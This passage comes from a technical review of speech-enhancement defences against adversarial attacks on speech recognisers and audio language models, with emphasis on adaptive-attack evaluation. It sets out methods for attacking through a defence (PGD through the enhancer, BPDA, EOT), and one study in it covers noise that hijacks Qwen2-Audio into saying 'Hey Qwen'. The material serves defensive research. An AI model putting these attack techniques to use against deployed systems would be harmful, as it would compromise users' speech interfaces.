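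| Attack strength | No defence | MP3 compression | Demucs as released | Demucs fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | 83.38 | 85.19 | 70.42 | 71.31 |
| 15 dB | 56.53 | 62.59 | 43.46 | 42.04 |
| 20 dB | 27.69 | 36.22 | 21.73 | 19.93 |
| 25 dB | 14.81 | 22.74 | 13.81 | 12.59 |
| 30 dB | 11.35 | 17.08 | 11.17 | 10.82 |
| No attack | 9.92 | 13.08 | 9.99 | 10.03 |

At 20 dB, the fine-tuned denoiser lowered the WER by 7.8 points, reversing about 44 per cent of the increase caused by the attack. At 10 dB, it reversed only 16 per cent. On unattacked speech, it raised the WER by only 0.11 points.

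The released version of Demucs, which was not trained to counter attacks, provided about three quarters of the gain at 20 dB. Sreeram and colleagues attribute the rest to the perceptual loss, but their fine-tuned model was also trained on fainter noise than the released one. They do not report a model fine-tuned on the same noise without the perceptual loss, so either change could explain the remaining gain.

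Training on added noise helps even against an attack that removes sound, which is a little surprising. This may be because Demucs, as a mapping network, puts a little energy back into the emptied bins. The poor results for MP3 would fit, since MP3 compression also discards faint components and would add to the damage. Sreeram and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The black-box attack deleted components up to a set SNR and did not adapt to the denoiser. An attacker able to send audio to the defended system could have kept deleting components until the transcript failed. Sreeram and colleagues note that they did not test white-box attacks, and suggest training on perturbations from actual attacks as a next step.

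### When the training pairs contain attacks

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2020) had already tried that step in *Characterizing Speech Adversarial Examples Using Self-Attention U-Net Enhancement*. Their enhancer is a U-Net, a network that shortens the waveform layer by layer, expands it again, and directly connects layers of matching length. It takes in a mixed waveform and outputs estimates of the speech and the perturbation. Attention gates let the network draw on other moments in the recording. Like Demucs, it is a waveform mapping.

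Yang and colleagues trained the first version of their enhancement model on LibriSpeech with recorded background noise at 0 to 15 dB. It worked well on that noise, raising PESQ from 1.97 to 2.88. They then tested it on adversarial speech designed to remain effective when played through a loudspeaker in a room. For the second version, they added adversarial examples to the training data.

| Measure | Attacked speech, untreated | After the U-Net trained on ordinary noise | After the U-Net trained with adversarial examples |
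|---|---|---|---|
| SNR (dB) | −1.52 | 7.68 | 7.92 |
| PESQ | 1.31 | 1.18 | 2.78 |
| STOI | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| STI | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The speech transmission index (STI) is another measure of intelligibility. Enhancement trained on ordinary noise raised the SNR of the attacked speech by more than 9 dB but lowered both its quality and its intelligibility.

SNR is misleading here because it reduces the whole error to one total. An enhancer can cut that total by suppressing the strongest parts of the perturbation while smearing weak consonants and high frequencies, which contain little energy but matter to listeners and recognisers. Even an enhancer that output silence would score 0 dB, because the error would equal the speech itself, and so would beat the untreated audio's −1.52 dB. SNR also ignores the direction of the error, so a small residue that still follows the recogniser's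 gradient counts the same as harmless hiss of equal energy. The two versions of the U-Net differ by only 0.24 dB in SNR, yet their PESQ scores are 1.18 and 2.78.

The recogniser, Mozilla's DeepSpeech, showed a similar gap. The attacker wanted DeepSpeech to output "open the door" and found the perturbation either by following the gradient or by an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies candidates and keeps the best. Yang and colleagues also tested a plain neural network and a U-Net without attention. The table gives the WERs in per cent.

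| Attack | Enhancer's training | Column labelled with the attack alone | Plain network | U-Net | U-Net with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ordinary noise | 85.90 | 72.97 | 67.46 | 66.12 |
| Gradient | with adversarial examples | 19.37 | 18.92 | 17.64 | 17.15 |
| Evolutionary | ordinary noise | 87.90 | 83.12 | 79.20 | 71.12 |
| Evolutionary | with adversarial examples | 19.45 | 19.42 | 18.44 | 17.42 |

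From these figures, the training data seem to matter far more than the architecture. Changing from the plain network to the best U-Net improved results against the gradient attack by about 7 points, while adding adversarial examples improved them by about 49. The attack also produced its exact phrase less often, with the rate falling from 83 to 18 per cent for the U-Net with attention.

However, if the third column gives the WER of unenhanced attacked speech, retraining the enhancer cannot have lowered it from 85.90 to 19.37. Something else must have changed between those rows, perhaps the recogniser, and Yang and colleagues do not explain what. The abstract reports an improvement of 2.22 points for the gradient attack, which is the difference between 19.37 and 17.15. On that reading, the enhancer itself contributed about 2 points of the 69-point drop from 85.90 to 17.15.

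Other figures disagree. PESQ before enhancement is 1.13 in the abstract but 1.31 in the table, and STI is 0.65 in the abstract but 0.67 in the table. STOI rises from 0.83 to 0.96 in the abstract, but from 0.84 to 0.90 in the table. The attacked speech has an SNR of −1.52 dB in the quality table but 10.12 dB in the description of the recognition tests. The paper reports no WER for benign speech, so readers can't tell how the enhancer affects transcripts of ordinary speech.

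Yang and colleagues also measured how much noise an attacker needed to get the target phrase every time, when the attacker could observe the inputs and outputs of both the enhancer and the recogniser. The gradient attack needed an SNR of 7.63 dB without the enhancer and −2.23 dB with it, which means a perturbation about three times larger in amplitude and stronger than the speech. For the evolutionary attack, the SNR dropped from 7.82 to −3.21 dB. The noise is loud enough to notice at all four SNRs, so we can conclude little from this result about the perturbations at 20 to 40 dB that a recogniser faces when audio arrives as a file.

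### Complex masks and the attacker's generator

Evidence on masking models trained with adversarial pairs comes mainly from speaker recognition, where the attacker wants to hide or fake a speaker's identity. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked in *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* whether a defender can restore the original recording. They used DCCRN and FRCRN, two enhancers that predict complex ratio masks and had placed highly in public noise-suppression contests.

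The perturbations came from different kinds of attack. MI-FGSM, which is similar to PGD but also carries over gradients from earlier steps, computes a separate perturbation for each recording by repeated optimisation. SSED is a trained network that generates a perturbation in a single pass. Chen and colleagues trained a separate enhancer for each attack and tested it only on that attack, which is the most favourable setup for the defender.

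They scored the speaker recogniser by its equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the setting where it accepts impostors as often as it rejects the right speaker. The EER was 1.21 per cent on the untouched recordings, and guessing would give 50 per cent. SI-SNR is a signal-to-noise ratio that ignores differences in overall loudness. The figures are for male speakers and the recogniser the attacker had used.

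| Treatment | MI-FGSM: SI-SNR (dB) | MI-FGSM: EER (%) | SSED: SI-SNR (dB) | SSED: EER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.23 | 56.74 | 32.43 | 18.62 |
| FRCRN trained on ordinary noise | 31.29 | 56.63 | 32.38 | 18.07 |
| DCCRN trained on adversarial pairs | 31.45 | 32.42 | 40.51 | 1.31 |
| FRCRN trained on adversarial pairs | 35.10 | 30.67 | 40.02 | 1.31 |
| Random noise added at 25 dB | 23.92 | 13.03 | 24.14 | 4.92 |

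Chen and colleagues trained an FRCRN, a masking network, on speech mixed with ordinary noise at 28 to 36 dB, about as faint as the perturbations. This did not teach it to remove the perturbations, and its output was practically as far from the original as its input. A masking network can easily leave audio unchanged, which protects clean speech, but here it also left the perturbation in place.

Training on adversarial pairs helped, but the recogniser's error rate against MI-FGSM was still about 30 per cent. Against SSED, the same enhancers brought the EER almost back to its normal level. Chen and colleagues suggest that SSED perturbations are easier to learn because they come from a fixed network, whereas MI-FGSM runs a fresh optimisation for every recording. Most attacks on speech recognisers also optimise afresh for each recording, so the MI-FGSM results are probably the better guide to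 how well enhancement would work against them.

Knowledge of the generator improved the results further. A remover with the same architecture as SSED reached 42.64 dB, and one that Chen and colleagues trained jointly with the generator reached 50.29 dB, close enough to the original to count as restored. But in joint training the generator also learns to make perturbations that the remover can undo. That suits voice privacy, where a speaker disguises a recording and a trusted recipient restores it, but no attacker would cooperate like this. The SSED perturbations in the table also came from the jointly trained generator. When the generator and remover were trained separately, the remover reached only 36.41 dB, though it still cut the EER from 23.99 to 1.53 per cent.

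The last row of the table weakens the case for trained enhancers. Adding random noise moved the recording further from the original than the attack had, but against MI-FGSM it helped the speaker recogniser far more than either mask did. The noise lowered the sound quality, and because the attacker had not prepared for it, the result doesn't prove that noise is a lasting defence. The result again shows that closeness to the clean waveform is a poor predictor of how a neural network will process the audio.

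AdvEst, the system for speaker identification by Joshi and colleagues, puts the same kind of training to a different use. A Conv-TasNet masking model estimates the clean speech, and subtracting that estimate from the input leaves an estimate of the perturbation itself:

δ̂ = x' − x̂

where x̂ is the estimated clean waveform. The training material was a store of about 190,000 attacks that had fooled the speaker identifier. Joshi and colleagues first tried the L1, squared-error and multi-resolution STFT losses. They found that existing denoisers and losses suited natural noise better than perturbations, and got better results from a conditional generative adversarial network. In that set-up a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real clean recordings from the enhancer's output, and the enhancer learns to make the two indistinguishable. An STFT loss keeps the output tied to the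 right recording.

Joshi and colleagues used their estimates of the perturbations to identify attacks. A classifier given the attacked speech identified the type of attack with 92.2 per cent accuracy, and one trained on true perturbations and given the estimates reached 96.3 per cent. Accuracy fell to 90.8 per cent when the classifier was also trained on estimates, so the estimates were informative but far from exact. They do not report whether the speaker identifier recovers when given the cleaned speech.

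AdvEst also got better at flagging kinds of attack that were absent from its training. In a test that left out unattacked speech, the EER fell from 21.4 to 9.1 per cent. Joshi and colleagues speculate that the enhancer handles unfamiliar perturbations badly, which makes them stand out. That would help a detector, but it would be a drawback in an enhancer meant to clean the speech.

### A hand-made mask and a codec

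Some filters need no adversarial training. Spectral gating is a hand-designed mask that estimates the background level at each frequency and turns down the bins that do not rise clearly above it. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, tried it on Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound as well as text. They also tried EnCodec, a neural network that compresses audio into a short code and regenerates the audio from that code.

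The attack was a four-second burst of computed noise, without any speech, that made the model output "Hey Qwen" every time. One version was sent as a file, and the other was played by a laptop and recorded on a phone. At full strength, spectral gating stopped the recorded version completely, but the file still succeeded in 70 per cent of trials. At 75 per cent strength or less, both versions succeeded every time. Reducing the noise was therefore not enough, much as Xin and Lv found that ratio masks weakened a backdoor trigger without disabling it. The attacker had also optimised the noise to work despite random gaps in the spectrum, which may have made it harder to mask, but had not optimised it against gating.

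EnCodec stopped the recorded version of the attack at every setting. It also stopped the file version at every setting except the highest bitrate, where half the trials still succeeded. The result for the recorded version is less impressive because changing the sample rate by 20 per cent had the same effect. Sadasivan and colleagues warn that an attacker who knew of these filters could prepare for them. EnCodec also helped an ordinary recogniser in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026), lowering Whisper's WER under attack from 38.5 to 10.5 per cent.

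### Current recognisers

In November 2026 Zhang and colleagues placed two public enhancers, Demucs and DeepFilterNet3, in front of Whisper and VibeVoice-ASR, a recogniser released earlier that year. Demucs is a mapping model. DeepFilterNet3 counts as a masking model because it applies predicted gains and short filters to the input. Neither enhancer was trained on attacks, and none of the attacks was designed to account for the enhancers. The table gives WERs in per cent for English speech. Without noise or enhancement, Whisper's WER was 0.9 and VibeVoice's was 1.4.

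| Added to the speech (SNR) | Whisper: no defence | Whisper: Demucs | Whisper: DeepFilterNet3 | VibeVoice: no defence | VibeVoice: Demucs | VibeVoice: DeepFilterNet3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise (15.2 dB) | 1.3 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| E2E-VGuard (12.9 dB) | 15.9 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 26.6 | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| AudioShield (−2.4 dB) | 42.8 | 9.9 | 10.7 | 51.3 | 9.7 | 9.2 |
| T-SemAttack (17.6 dB) | 125.9 | 96.8 | 114.0 | 103.9 | 42.9 | 37.8 |

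Both enhancers removed much of the effect of E2E-VGuard and AudioShield, two attacks from 2025. Zhang and colleagues' own attack, T-SemAttack, pushes the internal representations of the attacked speech away from those of the clean speech in several speech models, including Whisper's encoder, and penalises any part of the perturbation that rises above the hearing threshold. Under this attack, Whisper remained unusable with either enhancer, and VibeVoice, which the attacker had not used to craft the perturbation, still got about four words in ten wrong. The mapping model did better on Whisper and the masking model on VibeVoice, so this trial gives no reason to prefer either kind.

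CleanUNet had failed in much the same way against the fainter perturbations of Nafez and colleagues. T-SemAttack is audible. Listeners rated the sound quality 3.0 out of 5, and Zhang and colleagues compare the perturbation to café or street noise.

Another of their experiments helps explain why partial removal achieves so little. They scaled the perturbation down and measured the WER of a recogniser based on HuBERT, one of the models they had used to compute the perturbation. The WER was 193 per cent at full size, 158 per cent at three quarters and 59 per cent at half, whereas random noise with the energy of the full perturbation gave only 10 per cent. An enhancer that halved the perturbation everywhere would improve the SNR by 6 dB, which is respectable for noise reduction, but the transcript would still be mostly wrong.

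Zhang and colleagues' defence, ROSETok, is a speech tokenizer, a network that converts speech into compact features for a language model and can also turn them back into audio. They first trained it to reconstruct clean audio from speech with random noise. An additional loss pulled its internal features towards those that Whisper computes from the clean speech. They then trained it on 2,000 stored examples of T-SemAttack.

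They tested it with a small language model that predicts the intent of spoken commands from the features. Under T-SemAttack, the score rose from 62.4 after the first stage to 77.9 after the second. It fell from 93.0 to 92.7 on clean speech and from 92.9 to 89.3 with random noise. The test used the same attack as the training, so it is unknown how far the gain extends to other attacks.

In a smaller trial with random noise, removing the loss on Whisper's features cut the score on spoken commands from 60.0 to 5.2, while the quality of the reconstructed audio barely changed (PESQ went from 2.30 to 2.32). ROSETok feeds its features directly to the language model, so the result may not hold for an enhancer that outputs a waveform for an unmodified recogniser. But it suggests that such an enhancer might benefit from a loss computed on a recogniser's features, which none of the enhancers in the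 trials above had.

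## How is the defence tested against an attacker who knows about it?

In most of the trials so far, researchers computed attacked recordings from the recogniser alone and then measured how well an enhancer cleaned them. These trials therefore show only that the enhancer stops attackers who do not know it is there. A real attacker can study the installed enhancer for as long as necessary before computing a perturbation. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete and restricted only by the stated rules of the test, such as a limit on the perturbation's size.

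Security engineers normally assume that the attacker knows the whole design, an assumption called Kerckhoffs' principle. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply it to neural networks in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They allow a defender to keep something secret only if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each recording meet both conditions. An enhancer's parameters are a poor secret, because replacing them means training a new enhancer, and anyone can download those of a public model such as Demucs.

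Even tests against an informed attacker are often inadequate. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and got past every one, although almost all had already been tested with adaptive attacks.

One of the thirteen was a detector for attacked speech. It transcribes the first part of a recording separately and raises an alarm if the result differs from the start of the full transcript. Its developers had tried three adaptive attacks, which sometimes failed even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues took that as a sign of a faulty attack, since an attacker who can drown out the speech completely should always succeed. Their own attack minimised the recogniser's loss on the full recording and on its first quarter, half and three quarters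 at once. It produced the target phrase and fooled the detector every time. The median peak amplitude of the perturbation was 46 units on the 16-bit scale, against 41 for a recogniser without the detector, so evading the detector required a perturbation only about 1 dB louder.

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) mention this failure in *WaveGuard*, which presents another detector, and add that many defences for speech recognisers had not been thoroughly tested against adaptive attacks.

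### One attack through two networks

With y for the words actually spoken, an untargeted attacker who knows about the enhancer g looks for the δ that solves

maximise L(f(g(x + δ)), y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

A targeted attacker minimises L(f(g(x + δ)), t) under the same limit. One iteration of PGD then runs as follows.

1. Add the current δ to the recording and run the enhancer, which gives ŝ = g(x + δ).
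2. Run the recogniser on ŝ and compute the loss.
3. Work backwards through the recogniser to find v, the gradient of the loss with respect to ŝ.
4. Continue backwards through the enhancer to find Jᵀv, the gradient with respect to δ. J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each output sample of the enhancer changes when each input sample changes.
5. Use the signs of Jᵀv to update δ, and clip it, as in any PGD attack.

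The attacker repeats all five steps because J and v change with δ. An attacker who does not know about the enhancer leaves it out of step 1 and skips step 4.

A made-up recording of two samples shows how much step 4 can matter. Suppose the enhancer subtracts the average of the two samples from each. Suppose also that the recogniser's loss rises by 1 per unit added to its first input sample and by 0.5 per unit added to its second, so v = (1, 0.5). Working back through the enhancer gives Jᵀv = (0.25, −0.25).

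| Situation | Perturbation δ | What reaches the recogniser | Rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enhancer | (ε, ε) | (ε, ε) | 1.5ε |
| Enhancer, attacker ignores it | (ε, ε) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Enhancer, attacker includes it | (ε, −ε) | (ε, −ε) | 0.5ε |

This enhancer appears perfect when tested on stored adversarial files, but an attacker who knows about it still does a third of the original damage. Real enhancers are not linear, but they too have to let through the differences between one word and another, so the attacker can search for a perturbation among the changes they let through.

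Adaptive perturbations can be specific to the defence they were made for. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) describes attacks through a purifier and a speaker verifier together. One version of the purifier was very vulnerable, but the files that defeated it stopped working when the researchers removed the purifier. So adaptive attacks made for one enhancer are just a fixed set of files when someone uses them to test a different enhancer.

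### Gradients that lead nowhere

The attack above needs a useful gradient. Some defences spoil the gradient while leaving the system just as vulnerable, an effect Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. They studied nine image-classifier defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

Rounding each sample spoils the gradient because the defence's output stays constant over a small range and then jumps, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. MP3 compression and neural codecs contain similar steps. When a defence runs a network many times in sequence, the gradient can become tiny or huge because the chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the stages. Over 100 stages, multiplying the gradient by 0.9 each time leaves about 0.00003 of it, while multiplying by 1.1 makes it nearly 14,000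 times larger. If a defence uses random numbers, its gradient changes from run to run, so a step that helps the attack on one run may not help on another.

Demucs and Conv-TasNet should cause none of these problems, since they are differentiable and always give the same output for the same input. If PGD fails against one of them, researchers should look for a fault in the attack before concluding that the defence works.

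The standard way to attack through a step without a useful derivative is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass, but uses the derivative of a similar, differentiable function on the backward pass. The simplest substitute is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and so removes step 4. This works when the defence changes its input only slightly. Athalye and colleagues used it against PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model. The PixelDefend paper had reported 46 per cent accuracy under attack and dismissed attacks through the whole system because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required. With the identity substitute, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 9 per cent.

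A poor stand-in, however, makes a defence look stronger than it is. In the two-sample example, the identity function would lead the attacker to (ε, ε), the perturbation that the enhancer removes. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, codecs seemed more robust when the attack used the identity function than when it used a closer stand-in.

For a defence with random behaviour, the attacker averages the gradient over R separate runs, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT):

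(1/R) · Σᵣ ∇L(f(gᵣ(x + δ)), y)

Here gᵣ is the defence with its r-th set of random numbers. The random part of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√R, so it is a tenth as large with 100 runs as with one. The attacker has to average at every step of the attack. Tramèr and colleagues describe a defence that mixes each image with randomly chosen others. Its developers had instead averaged the finished perturbations from separate attacks, and measured about 57 per cent accuracy. When Tramèr and colleagues included the mixing in every step, accuracy fell to 43.9 per cent, close to the 42.5 per cent of the same model without the defence.

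These methods are still used, and they require a lot of computation. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) combines an identity stand-in with gradients averaged over several runs, each of which requires a full purification. The paper leaves a rival purifier out of its adaptive test because testing it would have taken too much computation.

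Athalye and colleagues list five signs of a spoiled gradient:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attack that uses no gradients does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no size limit sometimes fails.
- Random search finds working perturbations that the gradient attack misses.
- Raising ε does not raise the success rate.

Any of these is a reason to distrust a result, but their absence does not prove that the gradients are sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) say in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it does not cover every case.

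### Adding noise on purpose

Several trials combine an enhancer with randomised smoothing, which adds fresh random noise to each incoming recording. The system then computes f(g(x' + n)), where each sample of n comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. More noise hides more of the perturbation but also makes ordinary speech harder to recognise. Joshi and colleagues used σ = 0.001 with all their defended recognisers, a tenth of the ε at which PGD-500 overwhelmed the undefended recogniser. They describe the noise as masking the gradients that an attacker needs. An attacker can counter this by averaging gradients over many runs, so a test of a smoothed system should include such averaging.

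Smoothing can also come with a mathematical guarantee. In the version for classifiers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), the system classifies many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common answer. If the top answer has probability p₁ under the noise and the runner-up has probability p₂, no perturbation with ‖δ‖₂ smaller than

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

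can change the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

With noise of σ = 0.001, the smoothing guarantee is very weak for speech. If p₁ = 0.999 and p₂ = 0.001, it covers perturbations only up to ‖δ‖₂ = 0.0031. Changing each of the 80,000 samples in five seconds of speech by 0.001 gives ‖δ‖₂ = 0.28, about ninety times that limit. In practice, researchers therefore have to judge smoothing with this little noise by how well it withstands attacks.

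Voting is also harder with transcripts than with class labels, because noisy copies of a long sentence may all produce slightly different text. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) therefore uses ROVER to align the transcripts and combine them word by word. It also uses speech enhancement to help the recogniser cope with the added noise. The paper describes the result as provably robust only "to some extent".

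### What a sound evaluation reports

Readers need the benign, ground-truth and target WERs of the same system at the same settings. They also need results for several values of ε, up to a level at which the defended recogniser fails completely. If it never fails, the attack is probably flawed. When an attack doesn't limit the size of the perturbation, its success rate means little, so researchers should report how loud the perturbation had to be.

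The number of attack steps can greatly change the measured accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues re-ran PGD on a group of image classifiers that work together, whose developers had reported 48 per cent accuracy after 10 steps. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy to 26 per cent. Fifty steps lowered it to 20 per cent and 250 steps to 10 per cent, after which more steps made no difference. Repeating the attack from new starting points and adding a second kind of attack reduced it to zero. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack succeeds more often.

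They also recommend running several different attacks and counting an input as safe only if it survives all of them. Otherwise a defence can look good on average against each attack even though nearly every input fails against at least one of them. For a defence with random behaviour, they suggest fixing the random numbers and attacking again. If the attack still fails, the attack itself probably contains an error unrelated to the randomness.

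ε alone does not determine how audible a perturbation is, since the same ε can be faint in a loud recording and obvious in a quiet one. An evaluation should therefore also report the SNR and a perceptual score such as PESQ. This matters particularly for adaptive attacks, because a defence can be useful if it forces the attacker to make the perturbation audible.

### How much can 100 recordings show?

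Adaptive attacks take so much computing that researchers often test only 100 utterances. At one value of ε, PGD-500 on 100 utterances needs 50,000 forward and backward passes through both networks, and averaging over 50 runs raises that to 2.5 million. Joshi and colleagues used the first 100 utterances in LibriSpeech's cleaner test set. They cite the computing required, earlier work that used the same set-up, and the fact that the undefended recogniser did about equally well on the full set, with a benign WER of 4.34 per cent.

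The margin of error depends on what one assumes. If 100 utterances contain about 2,000 words, and the recogniser gets each word right or wrong independently with error probability p, the 95 per cent margin is

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/2000)

or 2.2 percentage points at a WER of 50 per cent. But errors are not independent. An attack tends to ruin some recordings and spare others, so 2,000 words carry less information than the formula assumes.

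The 2026 codec study allows a more realistic estimate because its intervals come from resampling whole utterances. The second column below shows its margins for 500 utterances. Margins shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the margins for 100 utterances are √5 times as large.

| WER (%) | Margin with 500 utterances | Scaled to 100 utterances | With 100 utterances, if words were independent |
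|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | ±1.0 | ±2.2 | ±1.1 |
| 24.7 | ±1.9 | ±4.2 | ±1.9 |
| 59.2 | ±2.3 | ±5.2 | ±2.2 |
| 104.7 | ±17.2 | ±38.5 | formula does not apply |

The margin in the last row is so wide probably because a few recordings made the recogniser output long runs of invented words.

These figures assume that the 100 utterances are a random sample and that errors vary between utterances about as much as in the codec study. The sample is not random, because it is the first 100 files and LibriSpeech sorts recordings by speaker. It probably covers only a few of the 40 speakers, so the true uncertainty is larger.

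Two defences with WERs near 60 per cent would have to differ by about 7 percentage points for the difference to be clear. Researchers can detect smaller differences by comparing the defences on each recording, which cancels out variation in how hard the recordings are. Small samples are also weak evidence that an attack never works. If an attacker's exact phrase appears in none of 100 transcripts, the true success rate could still be as high as 3 per cent.

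### Twenty-two transformations, tested twice

*Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) is a good example of careful testing. It covers 22 transformations, none of them a trained enhancer, placed in front of systems that identify speakers. The transformations included rounding, added noise, smoothing, filters, seven forms of speech compression and eight versions of a method that compresses the recogniser's features.

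The first tests used stored attacks on 1,000 recordings of ten speakers, with ε = 0.002. Without a defence, the system correctly identified 99.8 per cent of unattacked recordings and none of those attacked with 100 steps of PGD. Added noise raised accuracy under this attack to 81 per cent, and rounding raised it to 67 per cent. Both defences did worse against 50 steps, at 77 and 60 per cent. More steps make a stored attack stronger against the undefended system, but not necessarily against a system with a defence that the attacker didn't include when computing the attack.

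Chen and colleagues then attacked the defended systems. To compute gradients, they treated rounding and compression as identity functions and averaged over the random transformations. Most of the defences, including added noise, became ineffective. With AAC compression at a variable bit rate, accuracy under one attack fell from 90 to 20 per cent, and the perturbation was at most about 4 dB louder.

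Constant-bit-rate compression withstood the attack at fixed ε, but Chen and colleagues attributed this to their use of the identity function as a stand-in for the compression. The outputs of constant-bit-rate compression differed from its inputs much more than those of the other methods did, so they called for a better stand-in. An attack without a size limit still had a high success rate. Its perturbations were 33 dB below the speech for AAC and 35 dB for MP3, which is far louder than the 53 dB below for an undefended system but still within the range that Olivier and Raj consider imperceptible.

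The most successful defence combined adversarial training with feature compression, which groups similar frames from a random starting point and replaces each group with its average. On a second system, which distinguished 251 speakers, the combined defence reached 85.5 per cent accuracy under PGD-100 with gradients averaged over 50 runs, compared with 53.8 per cent for adversarial training alone. Chen and colleagues then strengthened the attack on 1,000 of the recordings, adding runs and steps until accuracy stopped falling and trying smaller step sizes. Accuracy fell to 60.6 per cent for the combined defence and 47.0 per cent for adversarial training alone, reducing the lead from about 32 points to 14.

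The margin of error on that difference is about 4 points with 1,000 recordings, assuming the two results are independent. With 100 recordings, it would have been about 14 points, as large as the difference.

The attack on the combined defence needed 27,500 gradient computations per recording, compared with 100 for adversarial training alone. Chen and colleagues count this as a benefit of the defence. Athalye and colleagues would disagree, since they argue that slowing an attack does not make a defence more robust. They seem right about an attacker who prepares a file in advance, but the extra computation could matter to one who has to attack live speech.

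Chen and colleagues also tested Kenansville, an attack that deletes sound and uses no gradients. Under this attack, the model with adversarial training alone identified only 0.03 per cent of recordings correctly, no better than a model with no defence. Its training had used only PGD, and a test with PGD alone would have missed the weakness.

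## Does the defence hold when the attacker optimises through it?

An enhancer trained on stored attacks gives almost no protection against a strong attack computed through it. It protects much better if its developers keep recomputing the attacks through both the enhancer and the recogniser during training, although loud perturbations still defeat it. The main evidence for both findings is a trial by Joshi and colleagues, who raised the word error rate of an undefended recogniser from 4.53 to 97.81 per cent.

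That recogniser is a hybrid system for LibriSpeech, in which a Conformer scores the possible speech sounds and a separate decoder searches for the most probable words. The Conformer is a neural network that combines convolutions, which pick up short local patterns, with attention, which links distant moments. The enhancer is Conv-TasNet, the masking network that applies its gains to learned features instead of STFT bins. The attacker knew the parameters of every network in the defended system and computed gradients through all of them.

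Much of the test set-up comes from Żelasko and colleagues, including the 100 test utterances, L∞ limits (ε) between 0.0001 and 0.2, and PGD-7 with a step of one fifth of the limit. For a recording with a root-mean-square level of 0.05 on the usual scale from −1 to 1, a perturbation that uses the full limit at every sample is 34 dB below the speech at ε = 0.001, 14 dB below it at 0.01 and 6 dB above it at 0.1. The results at 0.01 therefore mostly concern perturbations that a listener could hear.

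### Joint adversarial fine-tuning

Joshi and colleagues first trained the enhancer on attacks computed in advance. For their second method, joint adversarial fine-tuning, they connected the enhancer and recogniser in series and trained them on the objective

min_θ E[ max L(f(g(x + δ)), y) ], with the maximum over all δ such that ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

E is the average over the training recordings, y is the true transcript, and θ stands for the parameters that training may change. The inner maximum is exactly the problem that an adaptive, untargeted attacker tries to solve. The outer minimum is the defender's reply. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network, so a gradient attack approximates it, and training alternates between the two sides:

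1. Take a batch of clean recordings and their transcripts.
2. Hold all parameters fixed and run a gradient attack through enhancer and recogniser to find a perturbation for each recording.
3. Pass the perturbed recordings through both networks and compute the recogniser's loss on the true transcripts.
4. Work backwards through both networks and adjust θ to lower that loss.
5. Discard the perturbations and go on to the next batch.

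Step 2 makes training slow. If the attack takes n steps, each update needs n + 1 forward and backward passes through both networks, compared with one in ordinary training.

Joshi and colleagues tried two variants. In one, θ includes the parameters of both networks. In the other, the recogniser is frozen, so the gradient passes through it but updates only the enhancer. Freezing suits an operator who cannot retrain the recogniser, but the operator still needs gradients through it, which rules out a recogniser available only as an online service.

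### Seven steps and five hundred

The enhancer trained on stored attacks looks moderately useful under PGD-7 and nearly useless under PGD-500. The table gives results at ε = 0.01. "Damage undone" is the share of the attack's effect that the defence removes, measured from the undefended system's benign WER of 4.53 per cent.

| Defence | PGD-7: ground-truth WER (%) | PGD-7: damage undone | PGD-500: ground-truth WER (%) | PGD-500: damage undone |
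|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.63 | | 97.81 | |
| Enhancer trained on stored attacks | 40.61 | 39% | 94.05 | 4% |
| Enhancer tuned jointly, recogniser frozen | 10.29 | 90% | 25.40 | 78% |

PGD-7 is a weak test partly because of its step size. Seven steps of ε/5 move a sample by at most 1.4 ε, but crossing the full allowed range of 2 ε takes ten steps. If the first few gradients point the wrong way, too few steps remain to correct the error. A vocoder that Żelasko and colleagues put in front of DeepSpeech also gave much less protection once the attacker computed gradients through it.

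The jointly tuned enhancer does far better, but under PGD-500 the recogniser still gets about one word in four wrong. The enhancer does block the attacker's command. The target WER was 100.05 per cent, compared with 40.71 per cent without a defence, so the transcripts had almost nothing in common with the attacker's phrase. With only 100 utterances, the margin of error is probably 4 or 5 percentage points, far smaller than the gap between 25 and 94 per cent.

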